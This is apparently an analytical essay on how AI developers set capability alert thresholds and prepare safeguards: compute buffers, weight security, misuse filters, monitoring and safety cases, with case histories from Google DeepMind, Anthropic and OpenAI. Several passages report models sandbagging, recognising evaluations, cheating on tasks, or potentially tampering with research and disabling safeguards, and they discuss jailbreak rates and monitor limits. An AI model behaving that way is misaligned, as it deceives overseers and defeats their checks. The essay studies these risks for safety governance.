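Anthropic found its numerical rule hard to follow. In October 2024, it reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought numerical predictions might become necessary later.

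In the same update, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, and wanted to avoid rushed tests that failed to show a model's full ability. A longer interval can reduce test error, but it leaves time for more growth between tests. In six months, effective compute grows almost fivefold at the illustrative rate and nearly eightfold at the rate since April 2024. At the faster rate, a company that tested only every six months could cross the entire sixfold buffer between tests.

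### Whether compute is still a usable scale

Counting training operations is no longer enough to decide when to test, because a company that tested only when its count rose would miss most of the growth in capabilities. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated that growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic staff clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

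Effective compute is meant to include better algorithms, but the company has to estimate how much they contribute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains two ways to do this, using invented numbers for a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. One way is to estimate, from the scaling curve for the 2025 methods, how many operations those methods would have needed to match the new model. If the answer is 10^26, effective compute rose tenfold, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 3.3. The other way is to train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, so the gain from algorithms is only 2.5-fold.

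The estimates differ because some methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson prefers the second estimate for predicting how fast AI would improve without more hardware. The first is better for setting the width of a safety buffer, because the company needs to know the capabilities of the model it actually trained.

Both calculations need a measure of performance. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another form, and lower is better for both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this measure as a common one for comparing developers and setting safety standards. Loss has an advantage over most benchmarks because it has remained informative while models have saturated many of them.

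But pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, that difference corresponds to about an 80-fold increase in training computation. A company that measured its buffer by loss would have seen almost no change while its models crossed the equivalent of two sixfold buffers.

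A model with lower loss can even be less capable than one with higher loss, so a limit on loss could stop the weaker model first. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137.

OpenAI's recent pretraining losses also show that a steady trend can mislead. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster.

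A less dramatic explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the underlying research may not have accelerated much, but the buffer would still need to be about as wide, because the models improved much faster than their past trend suggested.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if companies keep finding better algorithms that a limit prevents them from using, capabilities could jump when the limit ends. A company that pauses training after an alert but continues its research should therefore expect its next model to improve by more than usual, and recalculate the buffer before resuming.

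Larsen and colleagues also show how a company could manipulate the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. Even without manipulation, comparisons between companies are unreliable. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. These problems matter less if a company is tracking its own progress using the same method and test text each time.

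Effective compute is still useful for estimating how wide a buffer should be, provided the company works backwards from the capability of finished models, but it is a poor guide to when to test. Kaplan recommends tracking loss together with models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Models do not improve evenly across skills, so an overall score can mislead about any one of them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that uses images. A model could also improve faster in biology or hacking than its overall score suggests. A company can use the overall trend for a first estimate, but it should check that estimate against the tests that trigger the alert.

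### How far tests can understate a model

The last term in the condition allows for tests that make a model look weaker than it is. The most common cause is incomplete elicitation, when testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, including best-of-N (keeping the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step before it answers). Anthropic believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

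Testers can measure part of this error. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. High elicitation meant better prompts, tools and scaffolds (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). A company could test one model both ways and convert the difference into effective compute. If better elicitation raised capability as much as the step from o3 to GPT-5 (0.14 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues), the margin for error would be a factor of about 2.3, and the 87-fold buffer would become 200-fold. Even that would be a minimum, since outsiders might find techniques that the company had not tried.

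Models can also improve after the test. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the scaffolds and extra computation that people are likely to use with them. This covers foreseeable improvements but not a new training method. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1 is equivalent to about a 21-fold increase in computation, although the two models had almost the same pretraining loss. No company would routinely add a margin that large to its buffer, so it is more practical to test again after any major change in training, even one that involves little or no new pretraining.

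Measurement is especially difficult for AI research, where companies also rely on their staff's judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's risk report from the same month and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how people used the model gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. With evidence this weak, a company cannot quantify the margin for error and has more reason to act as though a model has already passed the alert threshold.

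A more difficult problem is that models may recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately perform badly. METR looked for signs of this in GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system's review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

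This is reassuring about GPT-5 but less so about later models, because the check depends on reasoning that a reviewer can read and trust. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve. He also expects the main methods for auditing their alignment to deteriorate further, which would make it harder to check whether a model that recognises a test is behaving genuinely.

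Testers can estimate the error from poor prompts or tools by trying better ones. But a model that deliberately underperforms could score at any level below its true ability, so no fixed buffer would be wide enough. The company needs separate evidence that the model was trying, such as a review of its reasoning or further training on the test tasks to see whether its score suddenly rises. Without such evidence, a low score is not a good reason to conclude that the model is below the alert threshold.

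## What a company prepares once the alert is crossed

After a model crosses an alert threshold, the company has to finish its safeguards before a later model reaches the critical level. It assesses how close that level is, chooses and builds safeguards, and has testers attack them. Then it estimates the remaining risk, sets out its reasoning in a safety case, and asks for approval to release the model.

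### What the alert itself requires

At Google DeepMind, the alert determines only when this process starts. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. It expects most plans to focus on applying safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

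| Step | When Google DeepMind's framework requires it |
|---|---|
| Assess how near the critical level is, and analyse the risk | Alert threshold |
| Draw up a response plan | Alert threshold |
| Build safeguards aimed at the capability, and test them | Tracked or critical level |
| Estimate the remaining risk | Tracked or critical level |
| Obtain approval before external release | Tracked or critical level |
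| Write a safety case | Critical level only |
| Meet a recommended security level, or judge existing security adequate | Tracked or critical level (only critical levels have a recommended security level) |

The company says it applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels "where appropriate", so it can start early but has not promised to. A plan that only listed work for later would satisfy the framework but use up the safety buffer. A useful response plan gives each safeguard an owner, a test it must pass, and a completion date before the earliest date a model might plausibly reach the critical level.

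A company chooses its safeguards based on the bottlenecks it found in its threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to focus on preventing the model from helping users overcome those bottlenecks, for example by training it to refuse certain requests about software flaws or by monitoring its answers for certain patterns.

Some of these preparations take much longer than others. The times below are rough estimates and depend on how much a company has already built.

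| Preparation | Rough lead time | Test of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security for the weights | Months to years | Specialists imitating the relevant attackers fail to reach the weights |
| Misuse filters | Months for a first version, days or weeks for an update | Skilled testers find no reliable jailbreak in an agreed number of hours, and few ordinary users meet a refusal |
| Verified access for trusted users | Weeks to months | Nobody outside the approved group can get in |
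| Monitoring of internal use | Weeks to months | The monitor catches an agreed share of staged violations |
| Removal of dangerous training data | One training run | The retrained model scores below an agreed level |

### Security for the weights

Security usually takes the longest to prepare. Google DeepMind measures it on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. They identified 38 routes to the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

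| Level | Attackers it should stop | Capabilities for which Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | None |
| 2+ (Google DeepMind's addition) | The same, plus insiders and well-resourced attackers not backed by a state | Help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Substantially speeding up AI progress |
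| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations | Fully automating the work of its AI research teams |
| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations | None |

A company might move from level 2 to "2+" by adding background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team that looks for insider threats, round-the-clock incident response, and exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced hackers. Google DeepMind introduced this intermediate level in April 2026.

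Google DeepMind's reasons for stopping at that level of security differ by risk. For CBRN weapons, it expects the people a model would help most to be poor at stealing one. Anthropic made the same argument about novices, and it is just as weak when applied to well-funded groups. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that states might want the model, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage from a theft and thinks stronger security would hinder innovation too much.

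The label "2+" is also less informative to an outsider than it seems, because Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's goals for each level but not the concrete measures that the RAND report lists as benchmarks. Two companies could both report level 3 after taking quite different precautions.

Companies do not publish exactly where they are on the scale. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them broadly at level 3, which is not designed to stop states. If these estimates are right, the companies can meet "2+" but are at least a level short of what Google DeepMind recommends for a model that automates AI research.

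Closing that gap takes a long time because much of the work is physical or organisational. A company may need to redesign its data centres, buy different hardware, vet its staff and change researchers' day-to-day use of the weights. IFP, a think tank that wants the US government to make level 5 achievable, proposes a coordinated two-to-three-year effort covering hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. A taskforce at the Institute for Security and Technology is working on a standard for the same level. The taskforce also includes supply chains among the things to protect and treats keeping researchers productive as part of the problem.

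An alert threshold cannot give years of notice. At the long-run rate of 26-fold a year, effective compute grows nearly 700-fold in two years, whereas Google DeepMind sets its alerts only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. A company that expects to need security level 4 or 5 therefore has to start the slow parts of the work based on a forecast, years before any test result shows they are needed. If it waits for the alert, the only measure it can take in time is to stop running the model on systems that are not secure enough.

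Google hires or assigns people to try to break into its systems. A successful break-in reveals a specific weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers did not get through in the time they had. No company can hire testers with the resources of a major intelligence agency, so much of the evidence for levels 4 and 5 has to come from the design of the system.

### Misuse filters

Companies can build misuse filters faster and measure them better. A filter has to stop attacks, let ordinary users through, and cost little to run, and improving one of these often makes another worse. For example, a filter that blocked every question about chemistry would be very hard to get past, but it would be useless because it would also block ordinary users' questions.

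Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its filters. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a Claude model. The filters cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic and an increase in computation of about 1%. Most of the saving in computation came from screening in two stages. A lightweight classifier, which partly reuses the model's internal calculations, checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability.

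If a service handles ten million ordinary conversations a day, wrongly refusing 0.38% of them means 38,000 refusals, while wrongly refusing 0.05% means 5,000. Real attempts to build a weapon are so rare that nearly everyone a filter stops is innocent, even when the filter is very accurate. This is why companies resist making filters stricter. Cheaper and more precise filters improve safety because companies are more likely to leave them on.

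The figures for attack resistance need more care, because attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success. Someone who makes 50 attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If the company detects the pattern and closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 18%. The filter's effectiveness therefore depends on the monitoring behind it, and on how hard it is for a banned user to open another account. The danger is also greater if an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, because weapons work requires many answers.

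Adding a layer of safeguards helps less than multiplying the miss rates suggests. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated. But a company often trains both on similar examples, so an unusual attack that gets past one is likely to get past the other. The company has to test the layers together to measure how many attacks get past both.

The company also needs to know whether the filters cover the right subjects, because a filter could withstand every jailbreak on the topics it was trained to recognise and still miss a dangerous topic its designers left out. In its October 2026 safety report, Google DeepMind evaluates coverage separately from resistance to attack, for both cyber and CBRN misuse.

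### Access for trusted users

Filters are hardest to design for cyberattacks, because a person repairing a flaw and a person exploiting it ask many of the same questions. A company can address this through verified access, checking who users are and what they do, then giving approved users a version with fewer restrictions. Because defenders can use that version, the company can make the public filters stricter with less disruption to legitimate work.

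A company can also give trusted users early access. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Google first released the model to a select group of defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google opened it to everyone about two weeks later, on October 13. Early access helps only to the extent that defenders can find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them before attackers have similar tools. Two weeks is enough for a few urgent fixes to important software, but much too short for the many organisations that take months to update their systems.

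Approving outside organisations adds risk because each one brings its own staff, contractors and security weaknesses. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given an outside contractor. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, this happened on the day the model's limited release began. Since an approved version has fewer filters, a leaked login to it can be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak of the public version. A company should therefore test approved users' security controls before it opens the programme, and monitor their accounts closely enough to notice when somebody else is using them.

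### Monitoring internal use

When a company's own staff use a model to write code, run experiments or maintain security systems, the main concern is what the model itself might do, such as tamper with research or disable a safeguard. Filters on a public product do not address this risk. Google DeepMind's framework gives four examples of protection, though it does not require these particular measures: limiting what the model can access, monitoring its actions and passing suspicious ones to a person, auditing, and training it to behave as intended. Once a model has reached one of the levels for AI research or stealth, the company can choose its safeguards, but it must find the remaining risk acceptable before using the model for high-risk internal work such as building its security infrastructure or automating AI research.

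The company can also measure how ready its monitor is by having a model attempt forbidden actions in a contained environment and counting how many the monitor catches. The result depends on how inventive the attempts are, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

Monitoring of internal use has to be ready first, because staff often begin using a model well before its release. Companies also face the least outside pressure to build it, because while a customer may notice a missing filter, nobody outside the company can see whether internal use is monitored.

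### Lowering the capability instead

All these measures leave the dangerous capability in place and control who can use it. A company can instead try to train a model that is less capable in the dangerous area, as the Chinese developer Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as an existing model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training.

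During that extra training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) recounts how the company traced the improvement to security-related text in mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming material.

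It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model.

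Removing the data reduced the model's hacking ability only slightly. The share of tasks it solved fell from 90.5% to 81%, while Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new training would have added 57 points to Kimi K3's score, and removing the data took back fewer than ten. Most of the hacking ability evidently came with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, and the released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Removing data may work better for specialised facts that a model needs for little else, such as laboratory protocols for a particular pathogen.

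Moonshot argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro does not advance what attackers can already do, because it ranks behind closed models that people had already been able to use for three months or more. The company also expects defenders to benefit from the open weights, for example teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes this defence seriously but notes that it depends on Moonshot's internal test. The defence also relies on a comparison with closed models, whose makers can filter requests and ban users. An attacker may therefore prefer a slightly weaker model that no one monitors.

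Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since readers can't tell from a final score alone what a company's precautions achieved. But the removal falls well short as a safeguard, because it is hard to see why 81% would be safe if 90.5% was too dangerous to release.

Data removal is one of the few safeguards left to a company that publishes its weights, since outsiders can run the model without the company's filters, user checks or monitoring. Another is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model further and may undo either safeguard. The company also can't recall the copies if someone finds a weakness after release. It therefore has to finish testing before release, and test what the model can do after an outsider retrains it.

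Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards matter. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A closed developer's filters therefore delay wide access to a given hacking ability by about half a year, and defenders need to use that time to patch software.

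### The safety case and the decision to release

Once the safeguards exist, the company estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with them in place. Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how likely people are to get past them and what would happen if they did, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It also considers the protections on rival models.

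An invented example shows where such an estimate is fragile. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon, the safeguards stop 98% of them, and 1% of the rest could go on to cause severe harm. The expected number of severe events is then 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If the safeguards stop only 90%, it rises to one a year. Testing can narrow down the share that the safeguards stop, but the number of attackers and their chance of success are mostly expert guesses. A tenfold error in either would change the estimate more than most improvements to a filter would.

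When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind supplements this estimate with a safety case. The template by Goemans and colleagues is for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. That argument no longer works once the model reaches the critical level, so the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. This is harder to show, because one overlooked way around the safeguards can defeat the whole argument, whereas a model without the capability is safe even if its safeguards fail.

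The company then submits the safety case to its "appropriate governance function", which must find the remaining risk acceptable before the model's external release or high-risk internal use. If monitoring after release turns up new information, such as an incident, the company may revise the case, and important revisions go back for review. As an exception, the company can give a model to a few trusted testers before completing its capability assessment, if the governance function accepts the risk on the assumption that the model has reached the critical level.

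Google DeepMind also aims to tell governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It may then share test results and its plans for safeguards where it judges that this would help. An alert alone does not trigger any notice, although a government preparing hospitals or repairing its own software would benefit most from hearing at that point.

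### How preparation fails

A company can leave its standards undefined until it needs them. Google DeepMind reserves the right to determine specific safeguards when a model reaches a tracked or critical level, because it cannot always foresee which will suit future models and threats. That is a fair reason to leave a filter's design open two years ahead, but a poor one for not specifying what the filter must achieve. When the alert is crossed, a company could commit to how many hours of expert attack the filter must withstand and let its engineers choose the design. If the company waits until the model is finished, the people setting the standard will already know what the current filter can do and what a delay would cost.

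The same pressure affects decisions about whether a safeguard is ready. A team with a launch date will tend to read an ambiguous test as a pass, even if everyone on it is honest. Google DeepMind's framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but it does not name the body that gives final approval or require it to be independent of the team launching the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also internal. Separate reviewers are of little use if they see only the launch team's summary. They need their own testers and the power to delay a release.

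Finally, a filter can pass every test because its builders wrote the tests. Companies train filters on known jailbreaks, and a high score on similar examples is little evidence of how a filter will handle an attack nobody has thought of. For example, invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. In early 2025, the company put a revised version, which refused fewer harmless questions, on a public website and challenged participants to get answers to eight forbidden questions. In about a week, four of the 339 participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

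New attacks will keep appearing, so a readiness test should measure how quickly a company can repair its safeguards. Before release, the company can have outside testers secretly develop a jailbreak and use it on the live system, then time how long the monitoring team takes to notice the jailbreak and fix the weakness it exploits.

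## How much notice the warnings gave

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each warned that a critical level was near and later treated a model as having reached it. The notice each warning gave is the time between those two announcements.

In each of these cases, the company made a "cannot rule out" finding. It had not established that its model had reached the critical level, but the evidence did not exclude the possibility, so it applied safeguards as though the model had. Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into this judgement to allow for the limits of its threat modelling and tests.

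The table counts such a finding as the crossing. It uses publication dates, since companies rarely disclose when they first saw a result. The dates for Google's later models come from *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of the documents it publishes with each release.

| Company | Domain | Warning | Crossing | Months between | Safeguards ready at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cyberattacks | May 9, 2025, at the latest (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | October 13, 2026 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 17 | Safety training, filters, monitoring, action against abusive accounts |
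| Google | CBRN weapons, first alert | August 1, 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | October 13, 2026 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 14 | The same |
| Google | CBRN weapons, second alert | August 13, 2026 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | October 13, 2026 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 2 | The same |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons | February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | 3 | Filters, and security that met a standard narrowed days earlier |
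| OpenAI | Biology | June 2025 (public notice) | July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | 1 | Refusal training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks | December 2025 (public notice) | February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 2 | Safety training, monitoring, verified access |

Google has two rows for CBRN weapons because two of its models crossed the alert threshold a year apart, and the company changed its method in between.

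### Seventeen months in cybersecurity

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had not yet published a safety report for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in the version dated May 9, reports that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which suggested that models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future". People had therefore been using the model for at least two weeks before the public learned of the alert.

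Google DeepMind's response plan included testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. By August 1, when it published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it had deployed safeguards against cyber misuse and was still testing at the higher frequency.

The alert came early because the company had set it low. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the older test set, so if the company relied on that set alone, the cut-off was 4 or lower. (Google DeepMind later gave the score of the 2.5 models as 6.)

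After that, outsiders learned little about how quickly Google's models were approaching the critical level. Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and three smaller Flash models between May and August, and found each model below that level. Google DeepMind did not publish a cyber score for 3.1 Pro.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the critical level. Argon solved all 12 simulated attacks in the company's test, while the previous generation had solved five. Eleven months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had solved none of a set of 13. The scores are not strictly comparable because the sets differ in size, but that difference is far too small to explain the change.

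Even with a perfect score on twelve attacks, a model could fail about a fifth of such attacks, at the 95% confidence level. The test can also no longer measure improvement, so Google needs a harder one for its next model.

Telling outsiders that the model had completed five out of twelve attacks in full would have been a more useful warning than an alert that had already been active for a year. Earlier models had completed none, so this one was evidently close to the capability level the alert was meant to warn about.

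Seventeen months is generous notice. If Google's models improved at the long-run rate of 26-fold a year in effective compute, the alert came about 100-fold below the critical level, which exceeds the 47-fold buffer that a company needs for nine months of preparation at that rate. If they improved at the faster rate since April 2024, the alert came more than 300-fold below, which exceeds the required buffer of 87-fold.

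But some of the notice came from delays in Google's product line. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, writes that Google's chief executive had promised the next major model for June 2026. That model never came out, and Axios attributed the delay partly to poor morale at Google DeepMind. If a model as strong as Argon had appeared in June, the notice would have been 13 months. A company can't count on such delays when it sets an alert.

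### The first CBRN alert

In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold, so Google DeepMind considered it unlikely that any model developed before the next regular test would reach the critical level.

Twelve weeks later, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The model had reached the CBRN alert threshold, and Google needed further study to determine whether the model had also reached the critical level. The card disclosed both at once, so the alert gave no advance notice of the possible crossing.

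Deep Think shows why average growth is a poor guide to how wide a buffer should be. It belonged to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, and Google had trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques. Google DeepMind ran a full set of tests because of the "exceptional differences" between the two models. The rule that calls for extra testing after a jump in capability therefore worked, but the buffer was too narrow for the jump.

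The company released Deep Think with filters, tiered monitoring and action against abusive accounts. It had testers attack these safeguards and based the decision to release on an internal safety case. Its security met RAND's level 2, which its framework required at the time for the critical level. The company was therefore ready this time despite the lack of notice. It later concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

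### Better calibration or a moved line

On September 22, 2025, between the releases of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind (2025) published version 3 of its framework, which it said drew on lessons from using the earlier versions. Version 3 redefined the CBRN critical level. Previously, a model reached that level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The new definition covers actors with low to medium resources and requires that the model's help add expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios.

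Including people with more resources makes the level easier to reach, but changing the measure from ability to expected harm can make it harder. Suppose a model triples a novice's chance of carrying out an attack, from 0.1% to 0.3%. That is a substantial increase in ability, but if a hundred novices try each year, the expected number of successful attacks per year rises by only 0.2, and the company has to decide whether that is severe.

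Gemini 3 Pro came in below the new alert threshold in November, despite its strong biology scores. The company had either corrected an alert that was too sensitive or moved the threshold after a model crossed it.

Several facts support the first explanation. Google DeepMind had already cautioned in August that such an attack is difficult because it requires restricted materials and specialised skills that a model cannot supply. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro found that it saved time for people with technical training but gave others minimal help, and sometimes made them less effective. The company also kept its safeguards on and did not use the new result to avoid that work.

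Another model crossed the new threshold in August 2026, which is the best evidence that the company was not trying to put the alert out of reach.

The argument that the threshold was moved rests partly on timing. The company changed its method within two months of an uncomfortable result and did not publish what the old method would have found for Gemini 3 Pro. It also stood to gain from a result below the alert threshold, because it would then not need the safety case and possibly stronger security required for a model that might be at the critical level.

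Google's descriptions of its own models add to the doubt. In November 2025, it described Gemini 3 Pro's information on these weapons as accurate and "occasionally actionable". By February, it described Gemini 3.1 Pro's information as "highly accurate and actionable", though still without enough novelty or detail at critical stages. That sounds like a model approaching a critical level, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below the alert threshold.

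Both explanations may be partly right. Expected harm is arguably a better basis for the critical level, which is supposed to identify models that would do serious damage. But it is a poor basis for an alert, because it depends on how many people would try to misuse a model and how often they would succeed, which nobody knows well. An alert should respond to growing capability before those numbers are known.

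In May 2025, Google DeepMind described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, but by April 2026 it described them as only "marginally earlier". The revision probably improved the definition of the critical level but brought the alert too close to it. The first alert came 14 months before the finding on Argon, and the second came only two months before it. This comparison isn't conclusive, because under the old definition a model might have reached the critical level before Argon did.

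### The second CBRN alert

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published on August 13, reported the second alert. Experts had tried to get help from the model with two weapons scenarios. On average they gained only a modest advantage over someone using the web, but the company raised the alert because some of them obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios. It ruled out the critical level "with reasonable confidence" because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

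The best results that any expert obtained triggered the alert, while the company judged the critical level partly by the average. This is sensible for an early warning, but the average is a less convincing reason to rule out the critical level, because one skilled person who learns how to steer a model can teach others the method.

Google's previous full assessment for CBRN weapons had been in February. For the two models released in between, the company relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reasoned in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) that neither model was materially more capable in the areas its framework covers. It ran additional tests only for cyberattacks, where earlier models had already triggered an alert.

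Almost six months passed between full published assessments. Skipping full assessments in between may have been right for each model, but it meant only the areas with an active alert got extra attention. If models were already close to the CBRN threshold in the spring, more frequent testing would have detected the crossing sooner.

How much notice a warning gives also depends on which model triggers it. Google's Flash models are smaller and cheaper than its flagships. By August, Google had very probably trained much of Argon, a far more capable model. An alert from a small model gives little notice of a larger model's capabilities if the larger model is nearly finished. A company gets an earlier warning by testing partly trained versions of its strongest model, even if release is months away.

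On September 2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported that, based on results for 3.7 Flash, the new model was unlikely to reach any critical or tracked level. Six weeks later, the company could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons. The two findings don't contradict each other, but anyone who read the September card as a description of Google's capabilities would have been badly misled.

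### How Google released Argon

Kavukcuoglu announced Argon on September 30, 2026, two weeks before its general release. Until that release, only trusted cybersecurity defenders could use it. According to Mills, Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Google planned to widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers.

A two-week head start for defenders is a suitable response to the cyber finding, but it offers no comparable protection against CBRN weapons. Two weeks is too short to develop a vaccine or equip a hospital, and neither is a cybersecurity team's job. For CBRN risk, the release relied almost entirely on the safeguards built into the service.

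*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on the day the model became generally available, so the public had no advance notice. An outside biologist who disagreed with the assessment could not have objected before the release.

Google's staff had the model earlier. A Google DeepMind executive told Axios on September 30 that employees had been testing it "in recent weeks", and that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. The second CBRN alert therefore came perhaps a month before employees began to use the model widely. Google's framework allows this, but treating the publication date as the date of a crossing overstates how much notice the alert gave. For risks that arise inside the company, such as theft of the weights, the relevant notice period ends when the model exists.

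### Anthropic's three months

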